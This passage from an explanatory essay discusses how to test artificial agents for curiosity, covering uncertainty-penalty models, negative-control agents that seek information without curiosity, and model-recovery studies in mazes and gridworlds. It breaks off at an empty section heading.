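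V(s) = Σ Pr(s′) · [R(s′) + e^(−kH(s′)) · V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. R is the money received in moving to s′, and H(s′) is the entropy, in bits, of the win-or-lose outcome given s′. If k is zero, value depends only on money, and if k is negative, the uninformative set has the higher value.

The penalty multiplies value, so the price an agent will pay depends on the stakes. In design A, the expected winnings are 1 point. After 15 steps at one bit each with k = 0.01, the uninformed agent's value is e^(−0.15), or about 0.861, so the agent should pay up to 0.139 for early news. If the prize is halved, the most it should pay falls to 0.07, so it should refuse a price of 0.1. In design B, nothing is at stake, so it should never buy early news.

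In the original lottery, the informative cards removed uncertainty gradually. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, the average entropy after successive cards is 0.90, 0.77, 0.61, 0.38 and 0 bits. With the uninformative set, it stays at 1 bit. By the formula, a participant with a k of about 0.12 would be indifferent at 5 cents, the highest price on offer.

The model fit better for 37 of the 40 participants and for the group as a whole. Across all 4,405 choices, it scored 1,209 on the Bayesian information criterion, against 2,212 for the money-only model. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalises extra parameters. The model also fit better when Bennett and colleagues left out the trials with free information, scoring 718 against 1,032. Because the main comparison was with a model that gives useless information no value, the result is strong evidence that participants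 valued the information, but much weaker evidence that they valued it by this particular formula.

Other findings give the formula mixed support. Bode and colleagues found that the expected value of a coin flip predicted whether people would accept pain to learn the result, as one would expect if the stakes multiply the penalty. But the gap between the two possible sums had a separate effect, which the formula doesn't include. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, one group of participants rated how happy they were that a lottery would be played, and another rated how curious they were about its outcome. Greater uncertainty made people more curious but less happy, which fits the idea that uncertainty is unpleasant but doesn't show that people buy information to escape it.

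Two results count against the model more directly. In Bennett's second experiment, a card turned over every one, three or five seconds. The model includes the number of cards but not the time between them, so it can't explain why people bought less information when the cards were slower. A model that penalized each second of uncertainty would do worse, because it would give the informative set a larger advantage when the cards were slower. The effect of speed was small, and Bennett and colleagues suggest that people discount information that arrives late. The second result is that Wang and Hayden's macaques paid to see the outcomes of gambles they had not chosen. Those outcomes affected no payoff, so the formula predicts that the macaques should pay nothing to see them.

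Bennett and colleagues add that the penalty can be rewritten as a bonus for each reduction in entropy, with the same predictions. But without discounting, the reductions over a whole trial add up to one bit for either set of cards, because the final result removes any remaining uncertainty. The bonus therefore makes an agent prefer early news only if it excludes the final result or counts for less when it comes late.

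### The predictions together

The table gives each agent's best behaviour when the price is 0.1 and the other values are as above. The count-based agent is already familiar with declining in design B and sees new cue pictures on every trial in design A.

| Agent | Design A: early news | Design B: a result otherwise hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched agent without the bonus | Never buys | Never buys |
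| Count-based | Never buys | Buys about 100 times, then stops |
| Prediction-error, squared error | Refuses, even when the news is free | Buys on every trial |
| Information-gain, learning the coin's bias | Never buys | Buys three times, then stops |
| Information-gain, tracking each toss | Never buys; pays up to 0.097 if γ = 0.99 | Buys on every trial, at up to 0.69 |
| Fixed penalty for uncertainty | Buys on every trial, at up to 0.15 | Buys on every trial, at up to 0.15, if the penalty runs for 15 steps |
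| Bennett's uncertainty penalty | Buys on every trial, at up to 0.139 | Never buys |

Of the six agents with a bonus or penalty, only the two that dislike uncertainty should pay 0.1 in design A. An experimenter who saw a prediction-error agent buy nothing in Bennett's lottery would be wrong to conclude that the test can't detect curiosity, because the agent would have done what its bonus rewards.

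The closest published parallel is a set of proofs in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026). The agent faces an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, it makes a permanent choice about whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. If the agent skips the inspection, the display shows random digits and colours that reveal nothing about the alarm. Either way, the agent will notice if the alarm rings.

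The best policy for a count-based agent skips the inspection if its score covers 64 steps or more. Under two bonuses that reward unpredictable observations, the best policy skips it at every discount factor below 1. The best policy for an information-gain agent inspects if the score covers any finite number of steps, or at any discount factor below 1. But with no discounting and unlimited time, the agent gains two bits on average whether it inspects or waits, so its bonus no longer favours inspecting. For the same reason, early news in design A loses its value to the agent that tracks each toss. Viteri and colleagues attach no penalty to inspecting and calculate the best policies without training any agents, so their proofs show what each bonus rewards but don't establish what a trained agent would do.

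Even bonuses based on changes in belief can favour the less informative choice. In another of their examples, an agent can learn four random bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. One bonus adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the 16 possible answers. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three one at a time earns 1 per bit, for a total of 3, so an agent with this bonus should choose to learn less. An information-gain bonus favours learning all four bits.

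The positive control therefore has to have the kind of curiosity that the test claims to detect. Design A tests whether a subject values early news, so an agent that dislikes uncertainty is a suitable control. Testing whether a subject wants to know a result that has no consequences requires design B and an agent that tracks each toss. If either agent buys information when it shouldn't according to the calculation, the experimenter should look for a mistake in the training or a hidden use for the information.

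A small change to the task is sometimes enough to make an agent suitable. Bennett's first experiment had 112 trials. If design B used a single coin for that many trials, the agent learning the coin's bias would buy only three times, on fewer than 3% of trials, which could easily be mistaken for no curiosity. With a new coin of unknown bias on each trial, every look would be the agent's first look at that coin, worth 0.193 nats, so the same agent should buy all 112 times.

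## Agents that choose information without being curious

A test that detects every curious agent is of little use if it also flags many incurious ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that a subject is curious by s/f, where s is the test's chance of flagging a curious subject and f is its chance of flagging an incurious one. Starting from even odds, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a positive result raises the probability of curiosity to about 95%. If f is 0.6, it raises the probability only to 60%. Estimating f requires negative controls, because positive controls can only be used to estimate s.

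The obvious negative control is the matched agent without the curiosity bonus. By calculation, it would never give up reward for useless information, provided it makes no mistakes and already knows what each option does. Agents that learn from experience meet neither condition, and several kinds choose useless information even though nothing in their program rewards it.

### A learner that loses track

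In *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, Beierholm and Dayan (2010) built one such agent to explain the behaviour of two monkeys. In the original experiment, reported in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), thirsty macaques received either a large drink of water or a tiny one, with even odds (1 ml or 0.04 ml, according to Beierholm and Dayan). A couple of seconds before the drink, the monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it. One colour led to a symbol that revealed the size of the drink, and the other to a symbol that revealed nothing. On some trials only one target appeared, so the animals learned what both colours meant. The choice never affected the amount of water, but both monkeys gradually came to prefer the informative colour.

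An ordinary temporal-difference learner would not. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward that will follow each state s, and after each step it computes an error

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received and s′ is the next state. It then moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards removing the error. Both colours lead to 0.52 ml of water on average, so their values end up equal.

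Beierholm and Dayan add the assumption that the learner has to remember where it is in the trial during the wait, and that it sometimes loses track, more often when the reward it predicts is low. It then drops into a blank state with a fixed value and stays there until the water arrives, so the symbol gets no credit for the drink. After bad news, the symbol loses little value this way, because the drink is tiny anyway. After good news, the learner seldom loses track. After an uninformative symbol, it loses track fairly often, and in half of those trials the symbol misses out on credit for a large drink.

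As a made-up example, suppose the learner loses track on 2% of trials after good news, 30% after bad news and 10% after an uninformative symbol, and counts a lost trial as zero. The good-news symbol is then worth 0.98 ml and the bad-news symbol 0.028 ml, for an average of 0.504 ml. The uninformative symbols are worth 0.468 ml, so the learner prefers the informative colour by 0.036 ml.

In simulations, the model developed a preference for the informative target, much as the monkeys had. To match the difference between the two animals, Beierholm and Dayan changed only the parameter that sets how closely choices follow values. The model also reproduced the monkeys' slow change of preference when the experimenters swapped the colours, and the small rise in dopamine activity at the informative target. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka had interpreted that rise as a sign that the cells signal a benefit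 of information. Beierholm and Dayan conclude that informational accounts are "not necessary".

The model may be wrong about monkeys. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, including Dayan, 2016) reports no support for it in recordings from the lateral habenula, a brain region whose cells respond to disappointing news. The model can still serve as a negative control, because anyone can build the learner and it will choose information whether or not monkeys work the same way. An artificial agent with a memory might even acquire the fault by accident.

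### Whether a price would remove the preference

As Beierholm and Dayan point out, the monkeys gave up nothing for the information. They add that such experiments magnify a relatively small anomaly, and they expect lapses of engagement to have a modest effect under ordinary conditions.

A small bias can still look like a strong preference when information is free. The model uses a common choice rule called softmax, under which the probability of choosing the informative option is

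P = 1 / (1 + e^(−mΔ))

Here Δ is the difference between the two values and m sets how closely choices follow it. With the invented bias of 0.036 ml and m = 80 per millilitre, the learner chooses the informative colour 95% of the time. If choosing that colour reduces the reward by 0.05 ml, the share falls to about 25%, and at 0.1 ml it falls below 1%.

A test can therefore expose this learner by requiring it to give up water for information, if the amount required exceeds its bias. On these figures, the learner would give up at most 7% of its expected water. According to the University of Rochester, monkeys in a later experiment there gave up as much as 25%, which would require a much larger bias. Design B excludes the learner completely, because a result that doesn't affect any payoff predicts no reward and so cannot keep the learner engaged.

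### Random choice

Many reinforcement learning agents take a random action on a fixed share of steps to keep exploring. If that share is 10% and there are two options, the matched agent buys information on 5% of trials at every price, which makes it easy to recognise.

Softmax agents are harder to recognise because they buy less information as the price rises, just as a curious subject would. Suppose an agent playing the lottery of Bennett and colleagues cares only about money, but its choices follow its values loosely, with m = 0.2 for each cent of difference. It chooses information on 50% of free trials and 38% of trials at 5 cents. Its average over the four prices is 44.5%, slightly above that of the human participants, but unlike them it never chooses free information more than half the time.

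People also need time to learn which option gives more points, and they may choose the worse one in the meantime. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*. In their first experiment, 47 people chose between "Find Out Now", which immediately revealed whether they had won, and "Keep It Secret", which made them wait 20 seconds. "Find Out Now" averaged 40 points and "Keep It Secret" averaged 60, but participants had to discover this by playing. Another 52 people chose between a square and a triangle, which had the same payoffs as those two options but didn't reveal the outcome early.

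Both groups sometimes chose the worse-paying option, and both did so less as the task went on. The odds of choosing it were 1.76 times as high in the group that got information for it. In a second experiment with students, the ratio was 1.46. Only this difference can count as giving up reward for information, since the square-and-triangle group also chose the worse-paying option but got no information for it. Even the difference may partly reflect the informative option's inviting name and the happy or sad face it showed. A version for machines should give both groups the same labels and pictures.

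### Optimistic starting values

Designers sometimes start a learner with estimates far above any real payoff, so that it tries every option before settling. Suppose an agent without a curiosity bonus faces a version of design A that deducts 0.1 points for choosing the informative cue. The uninformative cue is then worth 1 point on average and the informative cue 0.9. The agent starts with an estimate of 5 for each cue, always picks the cue with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff. If every payoff equals its average, the agent chooses the informative cue 36 times in the first 106 trials and never again.

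In design B, a count-based agent also buys many times and then stops, so the shape of the curve cannot distinguish it from the optimistic agent. Charging for the uninformative cue instead of the informative one can distinguish them. The optimistic agent then buys the uninformative cue 36 times as well, because its purchases never depended on what the cue revealed.

Starting values can also distort choices in the other direction. In Beierholm and Dayan's model, low starting values with frequent large rewards made the learner choose information too often at first, while high starting values with rare large rewards made it choose information too rarely. Because the bias from lost engagement is small and develops slowly, these early effects can hide it for a long time. Discarding the early trials helps, but a rarely tried option may keep its inflated value long after the rest of training has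 finished. In Embrey's experiments, the gap between the groups did not detectably shrink over the 60 trials, which counts against starting values as the explanation there.

### Looking forward to good news

People may enjoy waiting for a holiday more once the airline has confirmed the booking. Economists call this pleasure savouring, and Iigaya and colleagues built it into a learning model that assigns no value to information. In their model, the value of a cue is

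Q = η · V(anticipation) + V(reward), with η = η₀ + c·|δ|

V(anticipation) is the total pleasure of looking forward to the reward during the wait, η₀ is the baseline weight on that pleasure, and c sets how much a surprise at the cue increases that weight.

The agent prefers the informative option only because surprise increases the weight it gives to savouring. Without this increase, good news would let it savour the full reward in advance on half of the trials, and an uninformative cue would let it savour half as much on every trial, so the total would be the same. With the increase, good news is worth more than twice as much as no news, so the agent chooses the informative option.

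The test can be run on a simplified savouring agent. In design A the wait lasts 15 steps, and at each step the program gives the agent 0.01 × |δ| × its predicted winnings. Good news raises the prediction from 1 point to 2, so the agent receives 0.02 points a step, or 0.3 over the wait. It receives nothing after bad news or an uninformative cue. Since good news comes half the time, the agent should give up at most 0.15 points for the informative cue. The agent with a fixed penalty for uncertainty should have the same maximum. If the chance of winning falls to 10%, the maximums are 0.054 points for the savouring agent and 0.070 for the agent with the penalty, which are still hard to tell apart.

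Changing the length of the wait does not separate savouring from a dislike of uncertainty either. Iigaya and colleagues had 14 men choose whether to learn immediately if an erotic picture was coming. The men were indifferent when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds and preferred to know when it was 20 or 40. Another 31 men showed the same preference at the two longest delays. In an earlier version of the mouse study, *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), mice became indifferent once the wait was shortened to somewhere between 1 and 4 seconds. Savouring predicts these results, but so does a dislike of uncertainty, because a shorter wait means less time spent uncertain. None of the models that Iigaya and colleagues compared with their own included a penalty for uncertainty.

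Offering good and bad news separately should better distinguish the agent with the uncertainty penalty from the savouring agent. Suppose one cue announces half of the wins and stays blank otherwise, while another does the same for losses. At even odds, each cue provides 0.31 bits on average, so the agent with the uncertainty penalty should give up as much as 0.047 points for either. By the same formula as before, the savouring agent should give up 0.10 points for the first cue and only 0.05 for the second. Design B separates the two agents more simply, because the savouring agent has nothing to savour in a result that brings no reward.

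A savouring agent is an awkward negative control because it values hearing information it cannot use. A test meant only to detect a preference for early news should flag this agent, but a test meant to detect a desire for information regardless of its content should not.

### Habits from tasks where information was useful

Suppose an agent without a curiosity bonus trains on a game in which it earns 2 points for correctly guessing a coin toss and can give up 0.1 points to see the coin first. Guessing blind earns 1 point on average and looking first earns 1.9, so the agent learns to look every time. If its network treats design A like the training game, the agent will keep giving up points there for information that makes no difference.

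Biologists have a similar explanation for starlings, with evolution in place of training. According to *To know or not to know?*, animals in the wild can usually act on information about food. A bird that learns it will not catch its prey can give up the chase and spend the time on something else. In the laboratory, it has to wait out the delay, but its decision mechanism still works as though bad news had freed that time. The preference for information would then come from a mechanism for getting more food.

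Human curiosity may have the same origin. Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, note that evolution could have made information rewarding in itself because it is so often useful. The origin of a preference does not determine whether it is curiosity, so the experimenter has to look at what the agent's choices depend on now. Choices made from habit should depend on how closely the test resembles the training tasks, while choices made from a desire for information should depend on how much information is on offer, even in a task that looks unfamiliar.

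To control for a learned habit of looking, an experimenter can train two agents without a curiosity bonus. One trains where looking helps, and the other trains with the same screens and penalties for looking, but where looking never helps. Any difference between them in the test comes from their training histories. If both agents keep learning during the test, the habit should fade, because each look now lowers the agent's reward. Fading is only weak evidence that the looking was a habit rather than curiosity, because some curiosity bonuses also fade.

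### Information with a hidden use

Sometimes a subject has good reason to give something up for information because the information is useful. Bussell's mice stayed at the port when the odour signalled water but left on nearly every trial when it signalled none. Leaving early brought no extra water on that trial, but it may have spared the mouse a dull wait. The researchers found no strong correlation between how often a mouse left and how strongly it preferred the informative port. Thau (2026), in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*, reports that Bussell went through many versions of the task before she was convinced that nothing else explained the choices.

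In software, using the information this way can greatly increase the points an agent earns. Suppose each trial of design A takes one step for the choice and 15 for the wait, and the agent can start a new trial as soon as it learns that the outcome is bad. An informed trial then lasts 8.5 steps on average and earns 0.9 points, or about 0.106 per step. An uninformed trial earns 1 point in 16 steps, or about 0.063 per step. If the number of steps is limited, an agent that only maximizes points should choose the informed trial every time.

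The remedy is to fix the length of every trial and run an agent that maximises only extrinsic reward, trained long enough to find any exploit in the task. The agent should also have a memory of past trials, in case the random number generator produces a pattern that helps predict the next lottery. If this agent buys information, the experimenter has to repair the task before testing anything else on it.

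Animals, perhaps unlike software agents, might also choose information because it lets them prepare for food by salivating or moving towards the tray, which could make the same meal worth slightly more. *To know or not to know?* describes this as an unlikely explanation when the animal gives up a lot of food for the information.

### What the animal experiments can separate

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether animals want information or only the cue that announces food. The second explanation relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral signal becomes rewarding after repeatedly appearing with a reward. This explanation also requires that a cue for food attract the animal more than a cue for no food repels it.

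Ajuwon and colleagues tested this with 24 rats. Two levers each delivered sugar pellets half the time after a 10-second wait, but only one signalled beforehand whether food was coming. Eight rats heard different sounds for food and no food, another eight heard a sound only when no food was coming, and the last eight heard one only when food was coming. By the end, the three groups chose the informative lever on 99.8%, 90% and 98.8% of trials, respectively. Rats with no sound for food therefore still came to prefer the informative lever, though they took longer to do so.

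This result may not show that rats value bad news, because silence had come to signal food. In the group that heard only bad news, the rats spent more time with their noses in the food tray during silences that preceded food. Ajuwon and colleagues accept that silence may have served as the good-news cue, so they cannot exclude conditioned reinforcement. Cues that announce only half of the wins or losses would reduce this problem, because silence would then leave the outcome uncertain. Choosing information also didn't reduce the rats' food, since both levers gave the same amount.

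Another check is to vary the odds of reward. A subject that wants information should value a result most at even odds, where it carries the most bits. Beierholm and Dayan cite an experiment by Roper and Zentall in which pigeons chose early news more often as food became rarer, although the news then carried fewer bits. *To know or not to know?* cites a more recent pigeon experiment in which the preference did increase with uncertainty. As rewards become rarer, the preference of Beierholm and Dayan's learner can keep rising if its choices depend on the ratio of the two options' values, or eventually fall if they depend on the difference. An incurious learner can therefore show something like the peak near even odds that curiosity predicts.

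Giving up a lot of food for information is weaker evidence of curiosity than it seems, because it rules out indifference and small biases but not a strong preference for good news. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it provides 80% less food, whereas rats are much more sensitive to the loss. Yet pigeons do not appear to seek information when only bad outcomes are signalled. Iigaya's savouring model also predicts that an animal will sometimes prefer a signalled 50% chance of food to guaranteed food, as some pigeons do when the wait is long.

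The dispute remains open. According to the 2024 review, curiosity, conditioned reinforcement and misfiring foraging rules could each be part of the explanation, and the rat and monkey results are compatible with curiosity and conditioned reinforcement operating together. The review also reports that goldfish learned such a task but showed no preference for early information. The researchers who tested them suggest that ordinary conditioning, which is widespread among animals, may not always be enough to produce that preference.

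### The negative controls a test should face

With an artificial agent, the experimenter can build each rival explanation separately and see whether the test mistakes it for curiosity. At a minimum, the test should face these agents:

1. **The matched agent without the bonus**, with the same training and the same amount of randomness in its choices. The experimenter also runs it with a costly option that reveals nothing, to measure how often it makes a worse-paying choice by mistake.
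2. **Optimistic and pessimistic learners**, which have no bonus and start with values far above or below the real payoffs.
3. **A learner that loses track**, built to Beierholm and Dayan's design, with a bias larger than the lowest price on offer.
4. **A savouring agent**, if the test claims to detect more than a taste for good news.
5. **A pair of agents with different histories**, one trained where information was useful and the other where it never was.
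6. **A thoroughly trained reward maximiser**, with a memory of past trials, to find any hidden use for the information.

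## Whether behaviour reveals which bonus an agent has

So far we have predicted choices from a known bonus, but a curiosity test on a language model has to infer an unknown drive from the model's choices. An experimenter can practise this inference on simulated agents by running them through a task and checking whether an analysis of their choices identifies the right bonus. A September 2025 study by Modirshanechi and colleagues came closest to this, though its task tests exploration and does not require giving anything up to get information.

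### A maze with a random region

The maze has 61 images, and both people and programs can explore it. Each image has three disks below it, and clicking a disk leads to another image. Six images form a path to a goal, so six correct clicks from the start reach it. Wrong clicks can lead to two trap images, whose only exit goes back to the beginning of the path.

At the fourth image on the path, one disk leads to a region of 50 images that has no reward. At each of these images, two disks lead to another of the 50 at random, and the third always returns to the path. The region works like a noisy television with a remote control. Modirshanechi and colleagues made the first disk each explorer clicked at the fourth image lead into the region, so that everyone entered it at least once.

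Each explorer played five episodes, each of which ended when the explorer reached a goal. There were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path led to the same one almost every time, with about a one in a hundred million chance of reaching a different one.

*Supplementary materials to “Novelty as a drive of human exploration”*, by Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, reports how agents with known bonuses behave in this maze. The researchers added 500 agents that clicked at random to the 500 with each bonus described earlier, which got no reward for reaching the goal. For each bonus, they adjusted how closely the agents' choices followed the values they assigned to actions, to make the agents find the first goal as quickly as possible.

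| Agent | Median clicks to the first goal | Episodes 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Searches get shorter, with less time in the random region |
| Novelty | 68 | Searches get longer, with more time in the random region |
| Surprise | 74 | Searches get longer, and many agents never leave the random region |
| Random clicking | 236 | No trend, and little time in the random region |

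The three bonuses are hard to tell apart in the first episode, because all of them lead the agent away from the traps and into the random region. In later episodes, agents seeking information gain tended to make shorter searches and spend less time in the region (correlations with episode number of −0.57 and −0.39, respectively). Both measures tended to increase for the novelty and surprise seekers, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. For the random agents, the correlations were about zero.

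The split follows from how each bonus is calculated. A jump to one of 50 equally likely images carries about 3.9 nats of surprise however often the agent has made it, while a click with a familiar result carries almost none. Novelty depends on how rarely an image appears. If an agent divides its time equally between the 50 random images and the eight others, each random image makes up 1% of its experience and has a novelty of 4.6 nats, compared with 2.8 for each of the others. Information gain fades both among the random images and elsewhere, because the agent's estimates stop changing.

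### Model recovery

Modirshanechi and colleagues also had people explore the maze and compared four models to find which bonus best described their choices. Three of the models had bonuses for novelty, surprise and information gain, respectively. The fourth had no bonus and explored only because it started with high estimates of task reward. Similarly optimistic learners can be mistaken for curious ones in a paid-information test.

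In simplified form, each model keeps two estimates for every action, Q_ext for the task reward it will lead to and Q_int for the bonus. It chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(w_ext · Q_ext + w_int · Q_int)

The ratio of the two weights sets how much the bonus counts relative to money, and their overall size sets how consistent the choices are. The model with no bonus leaves out the second term.

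The researchers fitted each model by searching for the parameter values that made the recorded clicks of two-thirds of the participants most probable. They then measured how well the fitted model predicted the clicks of the remaining third. Testing on new people keeps a model from scoring higher merely because it has more parameters.

A comparison like this always produces a winner, even when the models are so alike that the data cannot separate them. Model recovery guards against that. The researcher simulates agents with each rule, runs the same analysis on their choices and checks whether it names the rule that produced them. The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true rule and a column for each verdict. Here is an invented one, with 100 agents in each row:

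| True rule | Verdict: novelty | Verdict: information gain | Verdict: no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Information gain | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| No bonus | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The middle row shows that the analysis identifies 60% of the agents that seek information gain and mistakes 30% for agents with no bonus. The middle column shows that 60 of its 88 "information gain" verdicts, or 68%, are correct. The matrix also contains the two rates that determine how useful a curiosity test is. If any bonus counts as curiosity, the test flags 168 of the 200 curious agents, so s is 0.84, and 20 of the 100 incurious ones, so f is 0.2.

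Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated five groups of 60 agents for each of the four models and repeated the whole analysis on each group. The analysis identified the correct model for all 20 groups, including those with no bonus, so it distinguished curious agents from merely optimistic ones.

Twenty correct verdicts out of 20 do not rule out some error, because an analysis that was right only 86% of the time would still get all 20 right with a probability of about 5%. The simulated agents used parameter values fitted to the human participants, and the search for the best fit also started from human values, so agents with a much weaker bonus might be harder to identify. Each verdict also drew on 60 agents that shared one rule, which does not show that the method could classify a single agent. That matters less for software than for animals, because an experimenter can run 60 copies of the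 same program.

### What people did in the maze

Sixty-three people took part. The analysis left out two who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later episodes. The goal at the end of the path was worth 2 francs for 21 of the remaining 57 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

During the first episode, people learned to avoid the traps and drifted towards the random region, spending about 14 percentage points more of their time there in the second half than in the first. Afterwards, those who had found only 2 francs searched longest, which was reasonable, since they knew that better goals existed. But their searches were about as long in the fifth episode as in the second, whereas an ideal seeker of information gain would have lost interest. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the region,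 although they could not earn more by doing so.

At the end, the researchers gave each participant a sheet of images and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants drew each link on the route from the traps to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the complete route, so they were not simply lost.

The novelty model described most people best, followed by the information-gain model. With the fitted novelty model, Modirshanechi and colleagues could predict more than 40% of clicks in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by guessing. They also simulated agents from the fitted models and discarded those that got stuck or took far too long, roughly as they had done with people. They had discarded 10% of the people. The rate for simulated novelty seekers was closest, at 13%, followed by 18% for information-gain seekers, 35% for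 surprise seekers and 42% for agents with no bonus.

The recovery test makes this ranking more believable, but it shows only that the analysis can pick the true model when that model is among the four, not that people use any of them. Modirshanechi and colleagues say they "cannot confidently claim" that their fitted model reflects the true process, and suggest treating it as a summary of thousands of clicks in about 30 numbers. They also warn against ruling out optimism as a reason people explore. Their models with a bonus also include some optimism, so the result is evidence only against the idea that optimism about task reward is the whole explanation.

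This result may not carry over to a paid-information test. People in the maze spent only time and clicks on exploring, and the researchers left the effect of such costs to future work. For people who had found 2 or 3 francs, exploring could also have led to a better goal, so the information was potentially useful. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether exploration with a goal shares its drives with choices about non-instrumental information. Their successful recovery therefore supports a test that identifies a bonus from the way an agent explores. An experimenter would have to repeat the recovery with prices before trusting a test in which the agent gives up reward.

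### Environments built to separate the bonuses

A single maze with one random region may happen to suit the bonuses being compared. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a program that generates environments with chosen features, and tested agents with six known intrinsic rewards in them. Their "mixed" environments have 100 states, with 36 in corridors and 16 in each of four rooms. One room is easy to enter and hard to leave (the sink), one has exits to many distant places (the source), one moves the agent at random, and one is ordinary.

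Gruaz and colleagues measured where the agents spent their time over 10,000 steps in 50 such environments.

| What the agent's intrinsic reward favours | Where it spends its time |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Almost evenly across all states |
| States that are rarely visited or hard to reach from elsewhere | As for novelty, but it takes longer to even out |
| Surprise | Increasingly in the random room |
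| Surprise together with varied actions | Mostly as for surprise, but closer to random movement |
| Information gain | Everywhere at first, then as if it moved at random |
| Many options with predictable results (empowerment) | In territory it already knows, usually the sink |

Agents with different bonuses are easier to tell apart by their behaviour than the similarity of the bonuses would suggest. Gruaz and colleagues computed all six rewards along the path of a randomly moving agent that was still learning, and found a correlation of at least 0.87 between surprise and information gain. Both are high for an untried action and low for a familiar one with a fixed result. But an agent that chooses its path ends up in different places depending on which of the two rewards it receives.

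The six rewards still form pairs that an observer could easily mix up, especially novelty and the reward for hard-to-reach states. An analysis with novelty as its only candidate would probably label both kinds of agent as novelty seekers. The agent seeking information gain is recognisable only while it still has something to learn. After that it moves like an agent with no preferences, which spends most of its time in the sink. These patterns are also averages over 50 runs, so an experimenter can't tell from them how often a single run would lead to the wrong verdict.

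The layout of the environment also matters. When Gruaz and colleagues arranged the states in a line with many ways to fall into a sink, novelty seekers were among the best at discovering new states. In a branching tree they were among the worst, because they sometimes preferred a known route to a rare state over an action they had never tried. An earlier study, which used a maze much like the line, found that novelty best explained human exploration. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating that study in a branching maze before drawing a general conclusion.

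*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) used danger to tell known drives apart. The grid contained lava, which ended the episode, and ice, which made agents slip at random. The agent seeking information gain discovered the most but often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The agent seeking empowerment stayed where it started and never died.

Those agents used a ready-made description of the grid. When Mantiuk and colleagues switched to agents that learned their own description from images, the empowerment seeker explored all of its starting corner but still never left it. The researchers also had to compute empowerment and information gain differently for these agents, so the change in behaviour may have more than one cause. Whatever the cause, a pattern recorded from a simple agent may not identify the same drive in a more complex one.

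### Agents that learn with neural networks

The agents in Modirshanechi's maze planned efficiently and had no trouble telling states apart. Two neural networks with the same reward, however, can learn different habits if they start from different random weights.

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small tile mazes where an agent may have to fetch a key or open doors in the right order. Each agent had one of three known bonuses or none. The bonuses were a count-based reward, the prediction error of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and a reward for varying its own actions. They trained ten agents of each kind per maze and recorded where the agents went after training.

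They compared each bonus with no bonus by adding up the differences in visits to every square and dividing by the number of steps. This divergence is 0 if two agents divide their time among the squares identically and 2 if they never visit the same square. Across the four mazes that most agents could learn, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 for the count-based bonus, from 0.27 to 0.77 for prediction error and from 0.43 to 0.99 for varied actions. A divergence of 0.99 means that about half of the agent's steps would have to move to other squares to match the visits of the agent with no bonus.

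Heat maps of the agents' positions suggest some habits typical of particular bonuses. Count-based agents still strayed from the shortest route late in training, while agents rewarded for varied actions kept to a small area. However, the divergence figures can't be used to identify an agent's bonus, because prediction error changed behaviour least in two of the mazes and counting changed it least in the other two.

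It is unclear how much of the divergence comes from the bonuses. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report how much agents without a bonus differ from one another, and in two of the mazes, two of the ten such agents failed to learn the task. The highest divergence, 0.99, was for agents whose bonus had a weight of one millionth, and prediction-error agents with the same weight diverged by 0.77 in that maze. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for much of this, although even a tiny bonus could influence an agent that has not yet found any task reward. A control experiment should therefore first train several matched agents without the bonus and measure how much they differ from one another.

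Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and no task reward, to find the reward that best matched real flies. They then froze the networks' weights and tested them on a virtual treadmill. The treadmill was often useless for identifying an agent's reward, because agents with nine of the 20 rewards made no turns in some or all runs, or turned in only one direction.

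Averages were also a poor guide, because some untrained networks had about the same average preference for left or right turns as the flies. The researchers separated the candidates better by looking at how much this preference varied between runs and whether a network's internal activity predicted its later turns. The treadmill may also have hidden some differences, because it took away the sights and smells the agents had trained with, which left a bonus for unfamiliar sights little chance to show its effects.

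Behaviour can suggest the wrong mechanism. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Rajan and colleagues, 2025) applied methods from neuroscience and animal behaviour research to agents in ForageWorld, a large simulated arena with predators and patches of food that run out. The agents were recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They were designed without a separate planning system, but they behaved in ways that looked like planning. An observer who saw only their behaviour might have concluded that the designers had built in a planner. The study concerns planning, not curiosity, but an observer could make the same mistake about an agent that appears to seek information.

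### Where different bonuses look alike

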